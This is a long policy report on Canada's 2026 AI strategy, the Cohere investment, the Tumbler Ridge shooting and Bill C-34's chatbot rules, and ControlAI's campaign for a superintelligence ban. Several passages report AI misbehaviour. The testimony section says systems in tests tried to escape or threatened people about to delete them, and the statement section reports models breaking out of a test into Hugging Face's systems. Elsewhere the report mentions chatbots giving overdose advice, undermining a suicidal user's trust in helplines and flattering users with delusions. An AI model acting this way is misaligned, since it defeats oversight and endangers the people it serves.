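| AI agents for all post-secondary students | Details due by the end of 2026 |
| Privacy and online safety laws | Both bills still before Parliament; $176.3 million over five years for a commission to enforce them |

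In 2024, 6.1 per cent of firms used AI, and adoption rose by about 6.5 percentage points a year between then and 2026. The strategy was five months old, so most of the increase must have come earlier. Adoption now needs to rise by only about five points a year to reach the government's best-known target, 60 per cent in 2034. The government could meet that target even if its programmes had no effect, provided that the recent trend continued. To show that the strategy worked, the government would have to compare firms that received help with similar firms that did not.

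The budget also included $100 million over three years to help municipalities adopt AI and issue permits electronically, according to BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026). About $1 billion over five years will go to large federal technology projects. Another $1 billion for industrial research and development, in AI and other sectors, starts in 2028–29. In the budget, the government repeated an earlier promise of $150 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, and mentioned Carney's idea of an international AI body.

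### Sovereign compute

Training and running AI models takes data centres full of specialised chips. Canadian companies and researchers mostly rent this capacity from foreign firms, and Carney warned at the launch that other countries could use this dependence as a weapon. Sovereign compute means capacity that a country controls under its own law. ISED adds the practical test that a foreign government should not be able to restrict or withdraw it.

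Ottawa has been trying to build computing capacity since 2024, when the budget set aside $2 billion for private data centres, public supercomputers and help with companies' computing costs. That December the Trudeau government also offered $15 billion in financing for data centres, but The Logic (2025) reported that the scheme never began. Carney's first budget, in 2025, announced nearly $926 million for public AI infrastructure. Of this, $800 million came from the 2024 plan, according to BetaKit's *Minister Solomon* (2025). Asked why there was so little new funding, Solomon said the government wanted to "fix some key things" first.

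The supercomputer is one of the slower projects. On April 15, 2026, the government published *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), inviting applications to build it. In the strategy, the government promises it by 2031.

The 2026 budget added a promise to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign data centre capacity. (Data centres are usually measured by the electricity they can draw.) The aim is to stop the largest technology companies from reserving all the space in new data centres before smaller companies can afford any.

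Solomon described two ways to do this in BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026). Under an offtake agreement, the government promises to buy capacity from a data centre and then resells it to Canadian firms. The builder can borrow more easily because it already has a customer, but taxpayers bear the loss if nobody wants the capacity at that price. Under a backstop, the government supports the project's financing and pays only if something goes wrong. Solomon said he had not yet decided which instruments to use. Gowling WLG noted that the government had also not said which projects would qualify or how it would allocate the capacity.

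The budget's example is Bell Canada's planned 1.2-gigawatt centre in Saskatchewan, which would cost $52.5 billion. At the same price per megawatt, 500 megawatts would cost about $22 billion, far more than the whole AI strategy. That cost explains why the government wants to attract private money instead of building the centres itself. It also makes the size of the guarantees more important than the spending announced so far.

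Even then, most of Canada's capacity would probably remain in foreign hands. The strategy cites an estimate that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, and 500 megawatts is about 9 per cent of that. Partnerships under negotiation in June could provide 850 megawatts by then, though some of this may overlap with the budget's promise. ISED expects large foreign companies to supply much of the rest, and nearly all the advanced chips will come from abroad regardless of who owns the data centres.

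An earlier subsidy shows how hard the test of control is to meet. The federal government promised Cohere up to $240 million toward a $725 million computing project in Cambridge, Ontario. CoreWeave, an American company, builds and operates the data centre, and Cohere is its main tenant, according to ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*. The US government may therefore still have power over CoreWeave, even though the data centre is in Canada.

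Solomon accepts some dependence of this kind. When BetaKit asked him about Tenstorrent, a chip company founded in Canada and now based in the United States, he said it was "great" if such firms still invested and hired in Canada. His priority was to persuade the next company not to move.

### The stake in Cohere

On October 29, 2026, Carney announced that the government would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. The money is part of a funding round of up to $7 billion led by the German retail group Schwarz. Other investors include Nvidia and Bell's venture arm. The round would value Cohere at nearly $36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. If the government invested the full amount at that price, it would own about 4.5 per cent of the company.

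The Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that manages federal assets, will hold the shares and pay for them in stages. In return, Cohere promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and invest at least $1.7 billion in computing infrastructure by 2030. It will also keep its headquarters in Canada and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

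Solomon gave three reasons for the deal: to keep the company and its intellectual property in Canada, to give the public a share of any profits, and to get "a seat at the table". The first is the most convincing, because Cohere is merging with the German developer Aleph Alpha and could have moved abroad. The value of the seat is harder to judge, because a 4.5 per cent holding does not normally give an investor control and the government has not published what rights come with it.

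That secrecy drew much of the criticism. In the House, the Conservative MP David Bexte asked why Ottawa was putting in so much on undisclosed terms when wealthy private investors were eager to invest, according to the conservative outlet Juno News (*Carney's $1.6B Cohere deal sparks Liberal insider controversy*). Others questioned whether the government should pick winners at all. Jim Balsillie, former co-head of the company that made the BlackBerry, argued that the deal undermined the case for strategic public investment (BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment* (2026)).

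Solomon replied that the terms were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would weaken Ottawa's position in other negotiations. He has a point about the price, because the next company to ask for money would study it. But the government could publish the milestones Cohere must meet before each payment, and what happens if it moves its headquarters or creates only 500 jobs, without revealing what it paid per share.

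The investment also deepens the government's conflict of interest in testing Cohere's models, because a bad result from the safety institute could now reduce the value of a public asset. Cohere has promised to keep working with the institute, but the announced terms do not require anyone to publish the test results.

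## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the bill to regulate chatbots

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Others, including a 12-year-old girl, survived with severe injuries.

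After the shooting, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told police. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would put the companies behind popular chatbots under a federal regulator. The bill is one of the laws promised in AI for All.

### What OpenAI knew

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system detected the attacker's account. Staff then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell police. They closed the account, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling police.

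The families describe that decision differently. They say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Cia Edmonds, the injured girl's mother, put the number at 12. No court has tested either claim.

The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban on a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. In court filings, the company said she averaged about 30 messages a day from January 2025 through October, four months after the ban, and about three a day from November. It also said none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

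Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on February 24. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria allow for users who may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a time, and they would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June.

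Global News asked when the new criteria took effect and got no answer. The date is important because O'Leary described work that began "several months ago", probably before the shooting. If the criteria were in use before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence in time to call police.

O'Leary also promised better detection of banned users who return and regular checks on the automated system's sensitivity. Solomon later said OpenAI would apply its new criteria to old cases, but a company spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit. All these promises are voluntary, and the safety institute's review of OpenAI's protocols remains unpublished.

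### Lawsuits and investigations

OpenAI and Altman face 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. Edmonds first sued in British Columbia, then dropped that case and joined other families in California. Their lawyers explained that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about $470,000, and that British Columbia usually awards nothing to the family of a wrongfully killed child (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026)).

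Students and staff who witnessed the attack announced 30 more suits in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province and the local school district sued OpenAI later that month. They accuse the company of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and court orders to prevent another attack.

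OpenAI has asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss the cases. It argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that the company had no duty to alert police. California law can require a psychotherapist to protect people whom a patient threatens, but OpenAI says neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It also says ChatGPT is a service, so product liability would not apply.

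If the cases go ahead, OpenAI wants them heard in British Columbia, where the families would face the limits on damages they sued in California to avoid. Corley will hear that request on December 17.

On December 3, Corley ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, more than 4,000 pages according to the province. She allowed only narrow redactions, including for advice on making explosives and other weapons. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation as a reason for secrecy, but Corley noted that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had not asked for secrecy.

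British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could have influenced the attacker's behaviour. The office asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to hand over documents. OpenAI is challenging the order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

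### What Bill C-34 would require

Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced the bill on June 10, 2026. It would enact the Digital Safety Act, which covers social media, chatbots and any other online services that cabinet adds because they put children at serious risk. It would also create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada to enforce the Act.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that meets five conditions:

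- it communicates over the internet;
- the public in Canada can use it through a website or app;
- it holds conversations in ordinary language, with adaptive, human-like responses;
- people can use it, over several exchanges or sessions, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy;
- its developer or operator has not fully determined its responses in advance.

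The duties would apply only to chatbots with a "significant" number of users, a threshold cabinet would set by regulation, and to smaller ones that cabinet designates as a significant risk to people in Canada. Their operators would have three main duties.

The duty to protect children covers everyone under 18. Operators would have to include any design features the Commission required, such as parental controls, and check users' ages if a chatbot gave access to pornography. The bill's best-known measure, a minimum age of 16 for accounts, applies only to social media. Miller said chatbots could be very damaging to children but also had a role in education (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*).

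Under the duty to act responsibly, operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot produces any of seven kinds of harmful content: child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, content that encourages children to harm themselves, bullying of children, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorist content.

Operators would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot passes itself off as a human being, or gives advice while posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. They would have to reduce the risk that it encourages suicide, self-harm or serious violence, or manipulates users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people or from reality. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone else, the chatbot would have to stop and direct the user to help.

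The duty to be transparent would require each operator to keep records and send the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan would assess the chatbot's risks, give evidence on whether the safeguards work, and summarise the company's own research on harm. The operator would publish a version without trade secrets.

The Commission would have three to five full-time members, appointed by cabinet for up to five years at a time. It could summon witnesses, demand documents, send inspectors, give approved researchers access to company data, and order a company to comply. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has none of these powers.

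A company that broke the Act could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater, and each day of a continuing breach would count separately. Defying an order, obstructing an inspector or misleading the Commission would also be an offence, with a fine of up to $20 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. A company could defend itself in either case by proving due diligence.

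### How the rules would handle a threat

Suppose a man tells a general-purpose assistant that he plans to stab a former colleague on Friday. If the assistant is popular enough for the Act to apply, it must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct him to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let him talk to a person. The bill does not specify how long the interruption must last or whether he can start a new conversation.

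If the assistant encourages him instead, the Commission can investigate. But the operator's duty is to have adequate measures against such behaviour, and one bad answer would not prove them inadequate.

The company must then decide whether to call the police. The bill requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, after the Commission consults the police and the federal privacy commissioner. They would apply when content gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. A conversation that included a named victim, a weapon and a date would almost certainly meet that test. But company staff who read it would not break the law just by telling nobody.

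In its safety plan, the company would have to give its criteria for contacting police, if it had any, and the number of times it had contacted them. The Commission could then see, for example, if a service with millions of users had made only two reports in a year. An employee who thought the company's safeguards were inadequate could write to the Commission in confidence.

Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. The government chose not to require the same for threats of violence and left the question to a later review. The minister must begin that review within three years of the relevant section taking effect and recommend whether reporting should become mandatory.

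### What the bill leaves out

The Act would not apply to models that are still in training or that a company uses only internally, because the public cannot use them. AIGS Canada had pointed out the same gap in AIDA. A system that carries out long tasks with little conversation might also fall outside the definition, even if it could do more damage than a chatbot.

The bill also does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Instructions for making a weapon could count as terrorist content, but only if they were meant to help someone commit violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The same instructions given to a person with a private grudge might not count as harmful content. This gap is relevant to the Tumbler Ridge case because the conversations that Corley ordered released include advice on weapons.

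The bill does not mention loss of control. The Commission could add new types of harmful behaviour by regulation, and might use that power to cover chatbots that deceive users in ways the bill does not list. But it could act only on services already open to the public. The government's proposed 2023 amendments to AIDA, which Parliament never adopted, would have required developers to assess and reduce the risks of any general-purpose system before it went on the market.

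Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, asked MPs to add a narrower testing requirement. Before releasing generative AI, companies would have to show that they had tested it and protected it against hateful and non-consensual sexual uses, according to CityNews' *AI can aggravate medical bias against women, domestic violence, MPs told* (2026).

### The privacy bill, and where both bills stand

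Bill C-36, the consumer privacy bill from the same month, addresses AI through rules on personal data. It would require companies to disclose certain automated decisions and let people demand the deletion of deepfakes of themselves. Criminal law can punish the person who shares a sexual deepfake, but a victim may care more about having it taken down.

Bill C-36 would also give the Digital Safety Commission powers to enforce privacy law, according to Mondaq's *Regulations Rule In The Realm Of Privacy*. The same body would then both advise companies on when to pass a user's words to police and penalise companies for misusing personal information. This might make decisions more consistent, but it would give a new regulator a lot to do.

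Neither bill was law in early December 2026. Bill C-36 was still at second reading in mid-November. Bill C-34 had reached the House heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings. By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Bill C-34 must then pass the House and the Senate. Miller has said he is open to changes, and with a Liberal majority he can largely decide which ones pass.

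Parliament has argued mostly about the age limit for social media and the definition of hatred. The chatbot rules have attracted less attention, so they may pass with few changes.

### The dispute over the chatbot rules

Several witnesses urged MPs to pass the bill quickly. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a pediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, compared the spread of social media and chatbots among children to a vast unregulated clinical trial. She said chatbots had given detailed advice on overdosing, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

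Safety advocates welcomed the bill but wanted more. In Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Tessari L'Allié of AIGS Canada called it "an important first step" if the government drafted the regulations well. He wanted chatbots to recognise signs of distress, point users to help and end the conversation. The bill already covers most of this when a user states an intention or suicidal thoughts, but a person in danger may never say so directly.

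Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, was more concerned about chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, which can be dangerous for someone with delusions. The bill bans encouragement of violence or self-harm and some forms of emotional manipulation. Ordinary flattery would probably remain legal unless the Commission added it to the list.

Privacy advocates fear the rules will lead companies to watch their users more closely. Before the government introduced the bill, Geist (2026) told senators in *Why Social Media and AI Chatbot Bans for Kids Are Bad Policy* that what people type into a chatbot resembles a search query or a private message. He argued that requiring companies to monitor and report it would force them to build a surveillance system. He wanted Parliament to regulate chatbots' answers and design instead.

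The bill partly meets this objection. Most of its chatbot duties concern what the system says and does, companies do not have to search for harmful content, and reporting to police is optional. But a chatbot can interrupt a user who threatens violence only if something detects the threat. Detection need not involve a person, because the model already has to process every message to answer it. The greater intrusion comes when staff read the conversation and decide whether to send it to police, which the guidelines would encourage in serious cases.

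OpenAI was already doing both in 2025, without any Canadian rules. The bill would make that practice more visible, but could also extend it to companies that now monitor less. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) had warned MPs in March that adding chatbots to online harms law would mean giving up that law's protection for private messages. Bill C-34 exempts private messaging on social media but has no equivalent exemption for chatbot conversations.

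The Canadian Civil Liberties Association worries that platforms will suppress lawful speech to avoid fines, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*. Miller considers the bill's protections for expression adequate. These protections are weaker for chatbots than for social media. The bill states that a social media company's duty to reduce harmful content does not require it to limit users' expression unreasonably, but the matching section on chatbots lacks that sentence. The Commission would still have to consider freedom of expression and privacy when writing regulations and guidelines.

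Lawyers are also unsure which systems the Act would cover. According to the law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude clearly meet four of the five conditions in the definition, but it is uncertain whether they meet the fifth, the capacity to simulate a relationship. A company need not design or advertise its product as a companion to meet that condition, as long as somebody could use it as one. On that reading, a shop's help desk built on a large language model might qualify if customers could draw it into personal conversation.

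Cabinet could solve this by exempting single-purpose systems, and the minimum number of users would spare most small services, but neither regulation exists yet. The Commission would also have more than 30 separate powers to make its own rules, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*. AIDA's critics also complained that Parliament could not tell what it was voting on. That complaint applies less to this bill, which sets out the main chatbot duties itself. For example, a company would have to interrupt a user who threatens to kill someone, though it does not yet know what the Commission will accept as adequate.

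### Would it have changed what happened?

OpenAI found the attacker's account without the help of Bill C-34, but then made the wrong decision about how to respond. The bill would have left that decision with the company.

The guidelines might still have changed the result. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk is a much lower bar than the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI was looking for in June 2025. If the company had followed guidelines with that lower bar, it would probably have contacted the RCMP, since it now says its own looser criteria would have led it to do so. The province asserts in its lawsuit that one call could have prevented the shooting. A call would have given police eight months' warning, but nobody can know what they would have found or been able to do.

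The duty to interrupt would have applied only if the attacker told ChatGPT that she intended to hurt someone. The conversations that Corley ordered released may show whether she did. An interruption might have led her to a counsellor, or she might have ignored it. The bill also contains no specific duty to stop a banned user from opening another account.

The rule on interruptions better fits the case of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. Her mother's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT at first told Carrier to seek help but later reinforced her distrust of helplines. No court has tested the claim. Under the bill, each time Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would have had to direct her to a person who could help.

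A Conservative MP told the House that the government expects the Commission to need 12 to 18 months or more to start work (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). If Parliament passed the bill in mid-2027, the detailed rules might not apply until late 2028. The review of whether companies must report threats to police could begin as late as 2031, and its recommendation might not reach Parliament until 2032.

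## ControlAI's campaign in Parliament against superintelligence

ControlAI, a non-profit that started in Britain, is asking Canada to negotiate a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Bill C-34, by contrast, deals with chatbots that people already use. By mid-2026, about three dozen MPs and senators publicly supported the idea of a ban.

### How the campaign works

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. Samuel Buteau, who leads its work in Canada, used to be a senior AI safety scientist at Mila, where he worked with Bengio. By its own count, ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and Buteau met 34 of them in February 2026. If those figures are right, the group has briefed more than a quarter of Parliament, which has 448 seats.

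Miotti explains ControlAI's method in a progress report (Andrea, 2026). Staff write to legislators they have never met, tell them in person that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and ask them to support the campaign publicly. Many legislators have never heard the argument. Miotti thinks governments will accept the downsides of stopping superintelligence only if they take it as seriously as nuclear war, so he wants to raise awareness first. In his plan, national bans would follow, along with a coalition of countries that could enforce an international ban through inspections and sanctions. In March 2026, ControlAI had one employee working on the campaign in Canada.

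Buteau limits his briefings to the risk of extinction. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who talks with Buteau regularly, writes that Buteau has worked to stop a politician from confusing that risk with other issues. The narrow message lets an MP agree with it without taking a side on jobs, copyright or privacy. AIGS Canada asks for a longer list of measures and avoids foreign money for fear of being accused of interference. ControlAI comes from abroad, but members of three parties have signed its statement.

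### What MPs asked

In September 2025 the House ethics committee decided to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. On December 1 it questioned Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran Conjecture, an AI safety research firm. Leahy also advised ControlAI, which Alfour had helped found.

According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), Leahy asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, to start negotiating an international ban, and to keep anyone from building it in Canada. Alfour said countries must also control "precursors", the resources and abilities that could lead to superintelligence. These include data centres and AI that can do AI research without human oversight, since such AI could design a better successor, which could then do the same.

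Two Conservative MPs were worried about rival countries. Gabriel Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others did not. Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty, and whether Canada could use AI to defend itself against their AI. The witnesses answered that nobody could win a race to superintelligence, because it would escape the control of whichever country built it. They conceded that countries gain from stronger AI until they reach superintelligence. Much of Barrett's concern therefore remains. No government knows how close superintelligence is, so one that fears its rivals has a reason to keep going.

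Jacob Mantle, also a Conservative, noted that the federal strategy then in force listed commercialization ahead of standards and asked whether that order was right. The witnesses said making sure AI benefits people should come first.

Liberal members asked more about what the government was already doing. Linda Lapointe and Leslie Church brought up the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Alfour told Church that, as he understood it, the institute observes but does not regulate, and that somebody should have the power to constrain developers. Abdelhaq Sari accepted the danger but was not optimistic about an international agreement. He also asked whether the witnesses wanted to stop people from using AI or companies from developing it, given that most systems come from abroad. The witnesses said they wanted to stop the development of superintelligence and that they enjoyed using today's AI.

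Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois found the testimony compelling and complained that Solomon did not want to meet the committee. (Solomon appeared on February 5.) Thériault also asked about a rival proposal from the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, who had told the committee a week earlier that a worldwide halt was not yet politically feasible. The proposal was for countries to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical and legal means to halt advanced AI together later. One of the Conjecture witnesses saw value in this but warned against waiting for superintelligence to appear before using the switch, because the makers of a superintelligence might not recognise it in time.

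Piovesan, who testified later that day, preferred targeted rules like those of Britain and Singapore. Sari suggested that superintelligence would continue to develop under such rules, and Piovesan agreed that the rules would not necessarily stop it.

The committee returned to the subject on January 26, when AIGS Canada testified. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, testified a week later with Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, according to openparliament.ca. ControlAI says it has also testified before the House industry committee, which was studying AI in strategic industries and was still hearing witnesses in June.

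### What senators asked

Most senators do not belong to a party caucus, so party lines mattered less in the Senate. The human rights committee opened a study on February 23, 2026, by hearing from officials, who talked about bias, privacy and jobs (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). ControlAI says it has testified before this committee. The committee's chair, Paulette Senior, later signed ControlAI's statement.

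Leahy, by then ControlAI's US director, spoke to the transport and communications committee on April 15. He repeated his first two requests but replaced the third, a ban within Canada. He now asked the government to monitor the threat closely and plan for detailed scenarios, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). Under questioning, he still said that trying to build superintelligence should be illegal.

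Donna Dasko asked what a machine without human desires would want. Leahy said nobody knew, but that in some tests AI systems had already tried to escape or threatened people who were about to delete them. Dasko then asked how such a system could take political control of a democracy. Leahy told her to imagine a personal secret agent for every citizen, able to persuade, bribe or blackmail.

Duncan Wilson thought a ban would be like "squeezing Jell-O", because companies would move to countries without one. Leahy proposed starting with American allies and then making agreements with hostile states. He said countries should keep the right to defend themselves against any that still refused, as they would against weapons of mass destruction, though Canada could not do that alone.

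Paula Simons said she did not believe in the "Butlerian Jihad", a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. She asked Leahy no questions and instead asked Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, about children and chatbots.

Laidlaw wanted a law requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of their AI and report to an oversight body. She also said there should be "no-go zones", because managing a risk means accepting that some things will go wrong. That reasoning partly supports Leahy's position, since nobody could accept even one failure that ended in extinction. But Laidlaw doubted that countries would coordinate widely and thought Canada should look for like-minded partners.

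### What one committee recommended

After hearing witnesses, the Senate's social affairs committee tabled an interim report on June 18, according to the Senate of Canada's *Eleventh Report* (2026). The senators wrote that many experts had warned them of an existential threat from AI approaching superintelligence. They urged the government to develop a comprehensive AI law based on the precautionary principle, with testing before release and an independent regulator. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm.

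The senators listed emergency planning for superintelligence among subjects for further study, but did not recommend a ban. Their final report is due by December 31, 2026. Testing before release would also miss models that a company never releases. AIGS Canada found the same gap in AIDA.

The report contains the strongest parliamentary text on superintelligence, but it does not list ControlAI among the 29 witnesses or the written submissions. The committee heard the warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Duvenaud and Tessari L'Allié, among others. The campaign may have had some indirect influence, since Senior also sits on this committee.

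No committee is known to have recommended a ban.

### The statement and its supporters

ControlAI launched its Canadian statement a few days before the government published AI for All on June 4, 2026. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* defines superintelligence by its effects rather than by how far it surpasses humans. The definition covers systems that could endanger a country's security on their own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

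This definition makes it immediately clear to politicians why the subject is a security matter. It is less useful for deciding which systems to ban, because ControlAI does not explain how anyone could tell that a system could upend international stability before it did so. Escaping oversight is an easier criterion to meet, and models that few people would call superintelligent have already done it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

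The statement calls for Canada to negotiate a regime based on "trust but verify", a phrase from Cold War arms control. Countries would promise not to build superintelligence and let others check that they had kept the promise. ControlAI does not specify who would check, what they would inspect or what would happen to a country that cheated.

The statement also overstates one piece of evidence. It says that leading scientists and company heads have warned that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 declaration that Leahy and Alfour quoted to MPs said that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not claim that the dangers were equally large.

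The number of supporters depends on how one counts the Bloc Québécois. ControlAI's page first listed 13 names, but one of them, Martin Champoux, had signed on behalf of all the Bloc's MPs. Demski gave the total as 33 politicians, which would be the 12 people who signed only for themselves plus 21 Bloc MPs, including Champoux.

Three more senators, including Senior, had signed by mid-June, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The latest available list, counted the same way, has 36 signatories.

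| Group | Supporters by mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bloc Québécois MPs | 21, through one signature |
| Conservative MPs | 4 |
| Liberal MPs | 3 |
| Independent MPs | 1 |
| Senators | 7 |

The three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former cabinet ministers. Excluding the Bloc's collective signature, the campaign had persuaded 15 people, about one in eight of those it says it has briefed. Some Bloc MPs may have been persuaded in a briefing, while others may have gone along with their party.

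Miotti reports a much better rate in Britain, where about half the legislators ControlAI briefs go on to support it. But the British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which the government there had already promised. The Canadian version goes further by asking for a ban. ControlAI has reused the Canadian text elsewhere, not always carefully, and the German version still calls on Canada to do the negotiating.

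### The case for a ban

The campaigners point out that developers train AI models rather than program them, and so often cannot explain what the models do. Leahy quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how these systems work. The campaigners argue that developers who cannot explain today's models have no basis for promising to control one that is better than people at science, persuasion and war.

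Leahy and Alfour also told MPs that a mistake might be permanent, because a superintelligent system would probably be a computer file that could spread and that nobody could fully delete. Governments would therefore have to act before anyone built one. Leahy compared this with nuclear power, where a company must convince the regulator that a reactor design is safe before it starts building. He said nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligent system would be safe.

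The argument gets much of its force from the scientists who support it. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed an international open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The letter, as quoted by the Canadian website PACC, calls for the prohibition to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support. ControlAI's Canadian statement does not include these conditions.

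Their support is better evidence that the danger is real than that a ban is the right response. Hinton has endorsed ControlAI's statement, but in February he told the social affairs committee that he did not believe in slowing AI down, because it has too many good uses (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He asked for far more research on how to control superintelligence and for strict testing of chatbots. His positions are compatible if a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI development alone, as ControlAI promises.

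The witnesses also gave different timelines. Leahy told senators that experts widely expected superintelligence within two to five years. Hinton said most experts expected AI to become more intelligent than people within 20 years. Either timeline could justify starting talks now, but five years would leave little time to negotiate, ratify and enforce a treaty.

### Objections and replies

On a panel with Solomon in Montreal in September 2026, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that a figure such as 10 per cent for the risk of extinction was "not a mathematical result" but a "gut vibe check", and that it misled the public (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026).

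He is right that nobody can calculate the odds of something that has never happened. But ControlAI gave no percentage in its statement, and neither did Leahy in his testimony to either House of Parliament. Their argument requires only a serious chance of permanent harm, as does the precautionary principle. Without a number, however, nobody can compare the risk with the benefits a ban might delay, such as new medicines. ControlAI says its ban would preserve nearly all of those benefits, but whether it would depends on how strictly governments control the precursors.

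Gomez also suspects that talk of safety serves the leading companies. Amodei had called for slower development and asked Washington to relax competition law so companies could work together on safety. Gomez called that request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez also has an interest, because Cohere competes with those firms, but the French finance minister made much the same complaint.

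In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti also rejects the companies' proposal. He argues that only a worldwide ban, not a slowdown, would address the danger. A ban would fall hardest on the companies closest to superintelligence, so it would be a poor way to protect them. Gomez's objection applies more to the controls on precursors. Alfour and Leahy want limits on releasing models for anyone to download, and rules for every data centre. A large company could afford to comply more easily than a small one, and smaller developers often build on models that others have released.

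Another objection is that talking about extinction takes attention away from people AI is harming now. The two subjects compete for a committee's time, as when Simons chose to ask about children instead of superintelligence. Buteau's refusal to mix extinction with other issues could make that competition worse. Alfour replied to MPs that governments can both ban the development of superintelligence and make companies liable for the damage that existing systems do.

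Parliament's record in 2026 gives little support to this objection. The new laws on deepfakes and the bills on chatbots and privacy all deal with harms that people already suffer, and none deals with superintelligence.

A ban is also hard to define and verify. The campaigners testified that a developer might not recognise superintelligence even after building it, and if so, an inspector could hardly recognise it beforehand. ControlAI's draft British bill covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. A court could apply that test much more easily to a system that had already done such damage than to one still in training.

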